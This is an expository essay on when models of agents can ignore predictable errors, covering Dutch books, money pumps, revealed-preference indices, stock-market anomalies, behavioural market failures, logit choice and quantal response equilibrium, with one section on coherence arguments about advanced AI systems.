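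The bets can also be spread over time. As *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) notes, an agent who does not update beliefs by Bayes' rule is open to a Dutch book of this kind. Suppose the gambler thinks there is a 50% chance of a cloudy morning and, if it is cloudy, a 50% chance of rain. The bookmaker knows that on seeing clouds the gambler will overreact and put the chance of rain at 70%. The bookmaker makes two deals the night before:

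- The bookmaker buys from the gambler, for 50p, a ticket worth £1 if it rains. They cancel the deal if the morning is clear.
- The bookmaker sells the gambler, for 5p, a ticket worth 10p if the morning is cloudy.

If the morning is clear, the gambler loses 5p. If it is cloudy, the bookmaker sells the gambler a £1 rain ticket for 70p. The payouts on the two rain tickets cancel out, leaving the gambler 20p down, but the cloud ticket makes a net 5p, so the total loss is 15p. The bookmaker needs to know in advance only that the gambler will overreact, and roughly by how much. The forecasters in Bordalo and colleagues' data who overreacted to their own news could be exploited in a similar way if they bet on their forecasts.

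The gambler can decline to bet, or notice that two tickets worth £1 between them should not cost £1.20. A Dutch book therefore proves that beliefs are inconsistent, but it doesn't prove that anyone will lose money. Consistent beliefs can also be badly wrong. Someone who puts the chance of rain in the desert at 90%, and of a dry day at 10%, is safe from a guaranteed loss but will steadily lose bets against anyone who has checked the weather records. The commuter who takes the motorway through the roadworks makes a predictable error, but a money pump won't necessarily work against them, because their choices are consistent with a preference for motorways.

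### Whether capable agents maximise utility

Some writers on AI safety have used these arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They reason that a highly capable system would not let others drain its resources, and must therefore act as if it maximised *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) disputes that inference. The most often cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, lists conditions on preferences that hold exactly when an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, but it does not concern exploitation. Dutch books do, but they restrict an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The remaining arguments, money pumps, depend on assumptions that could be false.

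Thornley focuses on one of the conditions, *completeness*, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still be unable to choose if the egg came with a dollar. An extra dollar would decide the matter for someone who was indifferent, so this person's preferences are incomplete. If they started with the egg and the dollar, they might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. But their preferences don't force them to make either swap, and they can protect themselves by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They would then keep the album after giving up the egg and the dollar. Thornley shows that this policy never makes them act against a preference, as long as their strict preferences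 are transitive and they know which trades are coming. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves related results for a more general rule, including for choices under uncertainty.

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* defends the opposite view. Their agent has no preference between mushroom and anchovy pizza but prefers pepperoni to mushroom. If it starts with mushroom and trades only for things it prefers, it will refuse anchovy and miss a later chance to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. It could do better by committing in advance to certain trades, which would in effect complete its preferences.

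In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that an agent that looked ahead would take the anchovy to reach the pepperoni. Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know which trades they will be able to make. Thornley suggests that the agent could treat the uncertain trade as a lottery and still avoid a dominated choice, one that is worse by the agent's own standards than an available alternative. He concedes that a far-sighted designer might want to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences if some sequences of trades are more likely than others, and that an agent may have no reason to keep the gaps in its preferences.

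Thornley has the stronger argument about what avoiding guaranteed losses requires. An agent can avoid them and still have preferences that no single utility function represents. Wentworth's objection matters more for predicting an agent trained or designed for a particular environment, because the trades it is likely to face there shape its preferences.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds another gap in the argument. Nobody has produced a money pump for *continuity*, a condition that rules out treating some outcomes as infinitely bad. An agent that violated it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of disaster, and the same amount to avoid a 0.01% chance or any smaller one. That may be odd, but each payment buys a real reduction in risk, so the agent does not suffer a certain loss.

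Bales also doubts that capable agents would always avoid exploitation. Suppose a company's board has three members with these rankings:

| Board member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A majority of the board prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. The board therefore has cyclic preferences like the professor's, yet companies under fierce competition continue to decide by majority vote. Bales suggests that such cycles cause little trouble in practice, or that the benefits of voting outweigh the trouble. Protection against a purely hypothetical exploiter has no value. It also takes effort that might be better spent on, say, understanding the stock market, and it does not stop anyone from using fraud or threats instead.

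The argument still supports the weaker claim that pressure to perform well pushes agents towards consistency, most strongly in situations they often meet and where someone is ready to exploit them. But knowing that an agent is fully consistent would barely help a modeller predict it, because, as Bales points out, any behaviour can be modelled as maximising some utility function. The modeller also needs an account of what the agent values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that an agent with limited computing power could become consistent by abandoning its original goals, which would make it useless for its purpose.

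### Measuring the pump in shopping data

If the cost of inconsistency depends on how much someone could actually extract, it helps to measure it. Economists do this with *revealed preference*, which infers what people prefer from what they buy. Suppose a shopper buys apples and pears in two different weeks. In the first week apples cost £2 and pears £1, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 1 pear. In the second week apples cost £1 and pears £2, and the shopper buys 1 apple and 4 pears. The two baskets would have cost:

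| Prices | 4 apples, 1 pear | 1 apple, 4 pears |
|---|---|---|
| Apples £2, pears £1 | £9 (bought) | £6 |
| Apples £1, pears £2 | £6 | £9 (bought) |

In the first week, the shopper spent £9 on the apple basket when the pear basket was available for £6, which suggests they prefer the apple basket. In the second week, they did the reverse. No fixed utility function in which more fruit is better can account for both choices.

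Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that contradictions of this sort are the only obstacle to fitting a utility function to a shopper's purchases. In any finite list of prices and purchases, one basket is linked to another if the shopper bought the first when they could have afforded the second. Some well-behaved utility function fits every purchase if and only if no chain of links leads back to its starting point and includes a link where the second basket was strictly cheaper than the one bought.

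Real data nearly always contain a few contradictions, so economists also want to know how serious they are. *Afriat's efficiency index* measures how much the shopper's budgets must shrink for the contradictions to disappear. Economists multiply each budget by a number *e* no greater than 1, and count a basket as preferred only to those the shopper could have bought with the reduced budget. In this example the contradiction disappears once 9*e* falls to 6, so the index is 2/3. A shopper with no contradictions scores 1.

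The *money pump index*, which Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced in 2011, adds up the money at stake instead:

[(9 − 6) + (9 − 6)] / (9 + 9) = 6/18 = 1/3

The shopper could have bought the same fruit for £12 instead of £18 by swapping the two baskets between the weeks. If two shops charged these two sets of prices on the same day, a trader could buy each basket at the cheaper shop, sell it to the shopper at the other shop's price, and keep the £6 difference.

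The two measures can conflict. If the apple basket had cost £8.90 in the second week instead of £6, a tiny cut in the budget would remove the contradiction, and Afriat's index would be about 0.99. The money pump index would still be 3.1/18, or about 17%. When Echenique, Lee and Shum applied their index to records of households' food purchases, they found many contradictions, but most were small. Once they allowed for measurement error, they could not reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational. A model that treats such households as maximising a fixed utility function is therefore wrong in many cases, but usually only slightly.

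A possible money pump does not always indicate a mistake. Someone buys 1 kg of rice when it costs £1 a kilo and 2 kg when it costs £2 a kilo, spending £5 in total. Buying 2 kg at the lower price and 1 kg at the higher would have cost £4. But if they had a pay rise in between, buying more at the higher price could be a good decision. According to *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024), ruling out every pump of this kind requires the shopper to act as if maximising the value of the goods minus the money spent on them. This means an extra pound matters as much to them when they are rich as when they are poor.

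### Correction without an exploiter

An agent might also correct a predictable error without anyone taking advantage of it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky built a definition around this possibility in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online encyclopedia. An agent is *efficient relative to an observer*, within some domain, if it makes no real error that the observer can systematically predict in advance. Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms:

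- *Epistemic efficiency* means that the observer cannot predict the direction of any bias in the agent's estimates.
- *Instrumental efficiency* means that the agent's strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of.

Neither form requires the agent to be perfect. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares chess programs from 1985 and 2015. A person could spot quirks in the older program, such as moving its queen more than necessary. Nobody could find such a habit in the newer one without a computer's help, so a player surprised by one of its moves should assume the move is better than it looks. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky similarly argues that if a machine's preferences are circular in ways too subtle for us to notice, it may still make sense for us to treat them as consistent.

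Yudkowsky illustrates why a capable agent would be efficient with the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligent system might not know the exact number, but we should not expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high. The system could use any reasoning that led us to predict this error, and lower its estimate to compensate.

The argument requires that the agent can consider every hypothesis the observer can and, for instrumental efficiency, every useful strategy. The agent also needs the observer's information and must be able to correct the error without much difficulty. The inflation forecasters in Coibion and Gorodnichenko's data lacked the observer's information because they could not see the average forecast. In a comment on the Arbital entry, a reader tries to turn the argument into a proof by assuming that a superintelligence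 never keeps a bias it knows about and is better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. Efficiency follows from these assumptions, but the second is nearly the same claim as efficiency.

Yudkowsky accepts that companies make predictable errors. A company's share price often rises when it dismisses a chief executive whom many investors had long considered a bad choice. Those investors could foresee the damage but could not profit by correcting it, so it continued. Their trades could keep the share price free of predictable error without improving the company's decisions.

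In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that few conclusions require epistemic efficiency. Being efficient relative to people roughly means being smarter than them in every way, whereas most discussions of AI risk concern systems that are smarter in some ways. He argues that neither the safety problem nor the system's economic value changes in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way. Yudkowsky replies that efficiency is very plausible given enough cognitive power, and that it is a short answer to anyone who predicts that a powerful AI will overlook a plan they can see. He agrees that it is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires. A modeller usually needs only the weaker claim that they cannot predict the agent's errors within the domain being modelled.

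Even that idea is hard to state precisely. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, tries to do so for a hypothetical program that estimates a mathematical quantity from partial calculations. Suppose the program has to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the 20 numbers from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, which makes 90 in total. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, so after that calculation the estimate should be 90.5. The next calculation should not move the estimate in a direction the program could have predicted, because the program should already have made any change it could predict.

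ARC's researchers write this as

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

where *G* is the program's estimate of *Y*, Π is a set of calculations and Π′ is some part of that set. In other words, the program's estimate of what it will think after more calculation should equal what it thinks now. The trouble is that a program could satisfy the rule by recognising questions about its own estimates and printing the required answer. The rule also covers only the program's estimates of its own output, so it reveals little about whether its other estimates are sensible.

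They then tried requiring that the program's error multiplied by a predictor *X* average zero over some range of problems. This condition does not refer to the program's view of itself, and it is the same one that the regression tested in the ice-cream seller's errors. An agent can meet it by regressing the answers on the predictors, but only if it can compute the regression. For one simple type of problem, the researchers proved that finding the coefficients to combine two easily computed estimates is at least as hard as 3SAT, a standard problem for which no efficient method is known. For another type, the regression could produce a negative estimate of a quantity that cannot be negative, while a more sensible estimator failed the condition. They rejected the condition and left open how to state the principle correctly.

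The computational result also weakens the self-correction argument. An agent could have two rules of thumb that each predict some of its errors, but lack the computation needed to combine them. If it corrected its estimates using one rule, an observer who knew the other might still predict its remaining errors.

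## When a predictable error lasts anyway

A second-hand bookshop often prices first editions as ordinary copies. A dealer's trading can end this mistake only if the dealer notices it, can buy the books, and can resell them at enough profit to justify searching the shelves. The shop must then either learn from its loss or go out of business. It may do neither, because it still makes a profit on each book and never sees the resale price.

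On a stock exchange, the shop's role matters less because everyone trades at the same price. Traders who foresee an error can correct the price even if the people who made the error never learn. So before leaving out a predictable error, a modeller needs to know which of these conditions hold and whether the model describes the price or the people.

### Stock-market patterns before and after publication

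Finance researchers have published hundreds of company characteristics that seem to predict which shares will do better than others. An investor can exploit such a pattern by buying the shares predicted to do better and *short selling* those predicted to do worse (borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later). McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tracked 97 predictors over the years each original study covered, the gap between then and publication (56 months on average) and the years after publication. If a pattern was a fluke, its return should vanish as soon as the original data end. If it was a fair reward for risk, publication should make no difference. If it was a pricing error, it should shrink once investors have read about it.

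The average return was 0.582% a month in the original data. It was 26% lower between the end of those data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Flukes explain at most the 26% drop, since some investors probably learned of the patterns before publication. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to trading by people who had learned from the research. After publication, short selling also rose in the shares predicted to do badly relative to those predicted to do well, and returns stayed higher where the shares were costly to trade.

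*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) casts doubt on the role of publication. The researchers mechanically searched 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that had predicted returns over the same years as the published studies. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the mechanically chosen ones kept 51%. When Chen and colleagues allowed for a general fall in returns after 2004, which others have linked to information technology, the drop in returns at the end of the original data disappeared for all predictors except those that the original studies had explained as rewards for risk.

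However, McLean and Pontiff found that returns still fell by 53% after publication when they compared predictors within the same month, which removes any general trend. The comparison with mechanically chosen ratios is also imperfect, because many of those ratios concern the same themes as the published work, such as investment and share issues. Trading on a published pattern could therefore weaken similar unpublished patterns too. It remains unclear how much of the decline came from more investors noticing the errors and how much from cheaper trading.

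The decline itself is large. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, report the median monthly return on about 200 published patterns:

| Period | All shares | Larger companies only |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| From 2006 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Even small trading costs would wipe out the 0.07%. Some patterns did better than others among larger companies, but the spread between them was almost exactly what chance would produce. The result may not carry over to other countries. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, examined 241 patterns in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. They suggest this difference reflects barriers to trading elsewhere. A model of large American companies' share prices can therefore leave these errors out more safely than a model of tiny companies or foreign markets.

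### Why some error has to remain

Looking for errors costs money. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) builds a model around this point. Traders divide their money between cash and a risky share. Anyone can pay *c* to learn part of what the share will be worth, while those who don't pay see only its price. When informed traders buy, the price rises, which suggests to the others that the news was good. They can't be sure, because the price also moves with random changes in the supply of shares.

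As more traders pay for information, the price reveals more of it and paying becomes less worthwhile. If some traders pay and others do not, the two groups must end up equally well off, which requires

Var(value | price) / Var(value | information) = e^(2ac)

The top of the fraction is the variance in the share's value for a trader who knows only the price, and the bottom is the variance that remains for one who has paid for information. The number *a* measures how strongly traders dislike risk. If *ac* is 0.05, traders who rely on the price face about 10.5% more variance than those who buy information. A smaller gap would not justify the cost of information, and a larger one would lead more traders to buy it. Cheaper information narrows the gap. More random supply does not widen it, because more traders then buy information. If the price reflected all the information, nobody would pay for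 it, and so the price could not reflect it.

Only people who have paid for the information can predict the error that remains. The uninformed traders in this model draw the correct conclusions from the price, so they can't predict any return beyond the reward for bearing risk. A modeller who knows no more than they do loses no predictive accuracy by leaving the error out.

Trading against an error can also be risky. Suppose a fund manager uses clients' money to buy shares at £80 that are worth £100, and the price falls to £60 before it recovers. The possible gain has doubled, but the clients see a 25% loss and may withdraw their money. The manager then has to sell at £60, which pushes the price further below £100. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, point out that a fairly small number of specialists do most of this trading, with other people's capital. Their trading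 can therefore become ineffective just when prices are furthest from what the shares are worth.

The traders who cause an error may not go broke either. People who underestimate risk hold more risky shares, and risky shares tend to pay more on average, so these traders can earn higher returns than better-informed ones. This weakens Friedman's argument that selection leaves only those who behave as if they were optimising.

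### Mistakes that firms have no reason to correct

Someone who profits from a customer's mistake usually wants it to continue. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a monthly contract at more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass for $100. Paying by the visit would have been cheaper for 80% of them, and on average they could have saved about $600 of the $1,400 they paid.

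Gym users predicted 9.5 visits a month, but actual attendance averaged 4.17. If the forecast had been right, an $80 monthly fee would have come to about $8.40 a visit, and the contract would have been a good choice. Some people may prefer a flat fee because free extra visits encourage them to go, but that would not explain why they expected to go more than twice as often as they did. Members were also slow to cancel the monthly contract, which renewed automatically. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and cancellation.

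A rival may not win these customers by pointing out their mistake. Laibson (2018) explains why in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, using the example of a bank. Suppose an account costs £100 a year to run, and half of the customers carelessly run up £60 in avoidable charges. Competition drives the basic price down to £70, since the charges bring in another £30 per customer on average. Careless customers pay £130 in total, while careful ones pay £70 and go to, say, £10 worth of trouble to avoid the charges.

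A competitor with no hidden charges would have to charge £100. If it taught careless customers about their bank's hidden charges, they would do better to stay with that bank and avoid the charges, at a total cost of £80. The competitor would pay for the advertising and gain no customers. The mistake therefore survives even though both banks are under full competitive pressure and make no excess profit.

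In other cases, people want to correct a mistake but can't do so profitably, as in Arbital's example of investors who know that a company has a bad chief executive. Suppose the shares trade at £80 but would be worth £100 under a better chief executive. £80 is the right price while the current one stays, so buying a few shares brings no special gain. An investor could try to buy control of the company, but shareholders who expected a new chief executive to follow would hold out for nearly £100 a share.

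### How competition can stop a money pump

Competition protects people from some mistakes. In an example from Laibson, someone who believes that eating an apple will save their life still pays the ordinary price, because many sellers compete to supply apples. But if they believe only one farmer's apples will work, that farmer can charge them a fortune.

The same reasoning applies to money pumps. Consider a person who has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. On any day, they give later days half the weight of the present one:

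today's view: ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃
tomorrow's view: ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

Here *c* is the amount eaten on each day and ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Today the person cares equally about the second and third days. Tomorrow they will care twice as much about the second, but they do not foresee this. A trader who faces no competition can take advantage of the change, whereas competing traders must exchange food on different days one for one:

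| Stage | One trader with no rivals | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The lone trader makes each offer just acceptable to the person, and leaves them with less food on all three days. With competing traders, the person changes their mind just as much but ends up where they started. Every one-for-one trade keeps the total at 6 units, so no series of them can leave the person with less food on every day.

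Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version of this result. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, even if their preferences change over time and they mispredict their own future behaviour. The absence of money pumps in a market is therefore not evidence that the people in it are consistent, because there may be enough traders competing for their business to protect them.

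The protection is limited. If the person starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, competitive trading again leads to 3, 2 and 1. They eat more on the first day, so this is not a money pump, but Laibson shows that they are worse off by the standards they hold on each of the three days. The theorem also doesn't help the bank's careless customers, who overlook part of the price.

An earlier version of the paper, also called *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004), shows that, under mild conditions, a model of consistent consumers can fit any pattern of demand that inconsistent consumers produce. But if the consumers are inconsistent, that model will predict poorly in other markets. A good fit in one market is therefore weak evidence that the modeller has found the right objective.

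### Small mistakes with large effects

George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued in 1985 that a mistake can cost the person who makes it very little and still change the market a good deal. This is possible because profit is nearly flat around its peak. Suppose a firm with no costs sells 100 − p units at a price of £p. Its profit, p(100 − p), peaks at £2,500 when the price is £50. If it charges £52.50, 5% too much, its profit falls by only £6.25, or 0.25%. But its sales fall by 5%, from 50 units to 47.5, and its customers lose about £122 of benefit. The firm's loss grows with the square of the error, while the fall in sales grows in proportion to it.

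To explain recessions, Akerlof and Yellen used errors that can last because firms gain so little by correcting them. If some firms leave their prices alone when the money supply falls, each gives up little profit, but output and employment can fall noticeably. A model that leaves out this error will predict a firm's profit almost perfectly but its sales much less well.

Unpredictable errors can affect a market too. If shoppers misjudge each product's value by a random amount, every firm can profit by charging more than its costs, because some shoppers will overrate its product, even though nobody can predict which ones. Laibson reports that when the errors follow a normal distribution, raising the number of competing firms from 10 to a million cuts this markup by only about two-thirds.

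### Orderly markets without optimising individuals

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker imagined consumers who spend their whole budget but choose at random among the combinations of goods they can afford. If each has £100 to divide between bread and other goods, they spend an average of £50 on bread, whatever its price. They buy an average of 50 loaves at £1, 25 at £2 and 12.5 at £4. Demand falls as the price rises, as textbook theory predicts, because consumers can no longer afford the larger quantities.

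Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, simulated such consumers in a spreadsheet. Of the 14 individuals whose choices Peck lists, 8 bought more at a higher price at least once, but average purchases in the full simulation fell steadily as the price rose. Peck also shows that the average equals what a single optimising consumer would buy. If choices are spread evenly along the budget line, that consumer maximises √(xy), where *x* and *y* are the quantities of the two goods.

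An economist who saw only the averages could therefore infer an objective that none of the shoppers has, and might then calculate how much a higher bread price harms them, even though they have no preferences that it could frustrate. Cosma Shalizi makes this objection to using market data to measure welfare in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018). Becker wanted to defend conventional economics by showing that its predictions hold even if people are irrational. Shalizi replies that if the predictions do not depend on rational choice, their success gives no reason to believe that people choose rationally.

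Data on individuals are more informative, but they also need to be compared with random choice. To contradict themselves, the shopper who spent £9 a week on apples and pears at two different sets of prices had to buy more than 3 apples in the first week and more than 3 pears in the second. Each of these ranges covers a third of the budget line, so a random shopper would do both only one time in nine. A shopper who avoids contradiction may therefore have no stable preferences. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (Moscati and Tubaro, 2011) surveys six experiments that used Becker's random consumers as an alternative to the rational model.

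Becker's shoppers respond to prices that someone else has set. According to Econlib, the economist Israel Kirzner replied in 1962 that not everyone can take prices as given, and that at least some people must act purposefully for a market to reach equilibrium. Gode and Sunder (1993) later tested how purposeful the traders need to be. They replaced human traders in an experimental auction with programs that made random bids and offers, but no program could buy for more than the item was worth to it or sell for less than its cost. The programs achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

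If an item is worth £10 to the buyer and costs the seller £4, a sale at any price in between creates the same total gain of £6, and the rule prevents sales that would create a loss. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the result and finds that it also depends crucially on an overlooked detail of the trading arrangements. In such a market, a purchase at £7 shows that the item was worth at least £7 to the buyer, but not that the buyer was looking for the best deal.

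Public policy can make averages look rational too. Laibson describes an economy in which some workers plan their savings well, some accept whatever saving rate their employer sets, and some spend everything they have. A state pension and well-chosen employer rates can keep average spending from dropping at retirement, so the average looks as it would if everyone planned well. Individual records would look different, because many people would retire with no savings they could draw on and many others would save at exactly the employer's rate. A model in which everyone plans well would also be wrong about what happens if the government cuts the pension, because it predicts that workers would save more to make up for the cut, and those who spend everything would not.

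## Adding noise to the objective

Becker's imaginary shoppers choose at random, while the textbook consumer always picks the best option. *Logit choice*, which machine-learning researchers call softmax or Boltzmann rationality, covers the ground in between. If the options have values v₁, v₂ and so on, the agent picks option *j* with probability

P(j) = e^(λvⱼ) / (e^(λv₁) + e^(λv₂) + …)

The number λ is the agent's *precision*. When λ is 0, every option is equally likely. As λ grows, the agent picks the best option almost every time. With only two options, the formula depends on the gap between their values:

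P(better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × gap))

On an ordinary day the commuter's motorway is 2 minutes faster than the back road. If λ is 0.5 per minute, the commuter takes the motorway 73% of the time, and if λ is 1, 88%. At λ = 0.5, other gaps give these results:

| Minutes lost on the slower road | How often the commuter takes it | Average loss per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.22 minutes |
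| 2 | 27% | 0.54 minutes |
| 5 | 7.6% | 0.38 minutes |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.07 minutes |

The commuter often makes mistakes that waste little time but rarely makes ones that waste a lot. The average loss never exceeds about 0.56 minutes a trip, whatever the gap, so this kind of noise does the commuter little harm even when it makes individual choices hard to predict.

The rule also cannot fit the commuter who usually takes the slower motorway through the roadworks, whatever the value of λ. At any λ above zero, it implies that the commuter takes the faster road more than half the time.

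Guo and Gmytrasiewicz (2011), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality of Agents During Interactions*, give a practical reason for using the rule anyway. An observer cannot see which procedure an agent follows or where its computing power runs out, so Guo and Gmytrasiewicz treat these details as noise around the objective. The observer can still learn λ by starting with a range of possible values and updating it after each choice. In their example, an agent chooses repeatedly among actions worth 0, 2 and 10, and the observer starts out 99% confident that it will pick the best. If the agent picks each action once in its first three choices, the observer's confidence drops to 55%. After 30 choices split evenly among the three actions, it is 40%. The calculation is simple because the observer already knows what each action is worth to the agent, and inferring those values as well is harder.

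### Two derivations of the formula

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached a rule of this type in 1959 without mentioning noise. The lecture notes *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) give two of his axioms, that every option has some chance of being chosen and that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. It follows that the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to a fixed positive weight. An analyst can then predict choices from a long menu after seeing choices from short ones. If someone chooses the motorway over the back road with odds of 3 to 1, and the back road over the train with odds of 2 to 1, the weights are 6, 2 and 1, and the motorway's predicted share when all three are available is 67%.

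The weights take the exponential form if adding the same amount to every value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. This is a strong assumption, because it means that the commuter notices a 2-minute difference as reliably on a five-hour drive as on a half-hour one. A rule based on the ratio of the journey times, set to give the same 73% chance of choosing the faster route when the routes take 30 and 32 minutes, would give only 53% when they take 300 and 302. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that people rarely make a 25-cent error when deciding about pennies but often make one when deciding about hundreds of dollars. They report that a ratio rule fits better in experiments where the stakes vary that much.

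The other derivation starts from an agent that always picks the option that seems best at the time. Each option seems to be worth its value plus a random shock, vⱼ + εⱼ. Economists call this a *random utility* model. The shock may be a misjudgement or something the agent cares about but the modeller cannot see, such as a wish to stop at a shop on the back road.

To get the logit formula, the modeller assumes that the shocks are independent and follow an *extreme-value distribution*, in which the chance of a shock below *x* is exp(−e^(−λx)). Suppose option 1's shock is *x*, and write t = e^(−λx). Option 1 beats option *j* if εⱼ is below x + v₁ − vⱼ, which has probability exp(−t·e^(λ(vⱼ − v₁))). Independence allows the modeller to multiply these probabilities together. Averaging over all values of *x* then gives

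P(1) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−St) dt = 1/S, where S = 1 + e^(λ(v₂ − v₁)) + e^(λ(v₃ − v₁)) + …

and 1/S is the logit formula. Normally distributed shocks would give similar choices between two options but no simple formula for several. According to the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), Daniel McFadden completed the argument in 1974 by proving the converse, that logit probabilities imply extreme-value shocks.

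The formula is the same whether the shocks are misjudgements or hidden reasons, and it also follows from a model in which information takes effort to process. So a good fit does not show whether the commuter's trips on the back road were mistakes.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's assumption about odds fails when two options are nearly the same. Suppose a traveller drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then repaints half of its buses blue, and the traveller does not care about the colour. The logit rule now treats the car, the red bus and the blue bus as three equally good options and gives each a third, so the car's predicted share falls from 50% to 33%. A sensible forecast would keep the car at 50% and give each colour of bus 25%.

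The problem comes from treating the shocks as independent. If rain makes the red bus attractive this morning, it makes the blue bus attractive too. A modeller can cause the same problem by accident when listing the options. If the back road has two almost identical turnings and the modeller enters them as separate routes, the motorway's predicted share drops from 73% to 58%.

One repair, *nested logit*, puts similar options into groups. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, works out the bus example, in which the car's share becomes

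P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^(μ/μ_b))

Here μ is the precision of the choice between car and bus, and μ_b is the precision of the choice between the two buses. If they are equal, the car's share is a third, as before. If μ_b is twice μ, its share is 41%, and this approaches a half as μ_b grows further. The modeller has to decide beforehand which options to group together.

The lecture slides *Random Utility Models 2* describe another repair, *mixed logit*, which averages the rule over people with different tastes. If half of all travellers strongly prefer cars and half strongly prefer buses, repainting some of the buses only divides the bus riders, and the car keeps its 50%. Each person in the model still follows the plain logit rule, so the repair works for forecasting traffic but not for forecasting the choice of one traveller who has no strong preference.

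### When the other players are noisy too

In a game, an option's value depends on what the other players do, and they make mistakes too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) extended noisy choice to this setting in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player's choice probabilities are a noisy response to the other players' actual probabilities. The equilibrium is a fixed point, so a modeller who uses its probabilities to calculate each option's average payoff, then puts those payoffs into the logit rule, gets the same probabilities back. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists. With logit choice, it approaches a *Nash equilibrium* as the noise disappears. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player could gain by changing only their own.

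Matching pennies shows how far apart the two can be. One player picks a row and the other a column, and the table gives their payoffs in cents, with the row player's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | X, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Let *q* be the probability of top and *p* the probability of left. Then

row player's gain from top over bottom = Xp − 40
column player's gain from left over right = 40 − 80q

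In the Nash equilibrium both gains are zero. If top paid more, for example, the row player would always choose it, the column player would always respond with right, and the row player would then want to switch to bottom. Setting both gains to zero gives a *q* of 50% and a *p* of 40/*X*, so the row player's payoff *X* affects only the column player's behaviour. Raising *X* from 80 to 320 cuts the share of left from 50% to 12.5% but leaves the share of top at 50%, because at any other share the column player would prefer one option to the other.

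Now suppose that X is 320 and both players follow the logit rule with λ = 0.05 for each cent. The equilibrium has to satisfy

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.05(320p − 40)))
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.05(40 − 80q)))

and the solution is about 82% top and 22% left. When the column player picks left 22% of the time, top is worth about 30 cents more than bottom, which the logit rule turns into 82%. When the row player picks top 82% of the time, right is worth about 26 cents more than left, which the rule turns into 78%.

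The row player's own payoff matters here because the column player is noisy. To make the row player indifferent, the column player would have to choose right 87.5% of the time. A noisy player does that only if right is clearly better, which requires the row player to favour top. Goeree and colleagues (2005) prove that the effect does not depend on the logit formula. Suppose X rose and the row player did not choose top more often. The column player would then choose left at least as often as before. Top would be worth more, because X is higher and left is no less likely, so the row player would choose top more often, which contradicts the assumption.

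Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested three versions of this game for *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), with people who played it once:

| X | Nash equilibrium | What people chose |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% top, 50% left | 48% top, 48% left |
| 320 | 50% top, 12.5% left | 96% top, 16% left |
| 44 | 50% top, 91% left | 8% top, 80% left |

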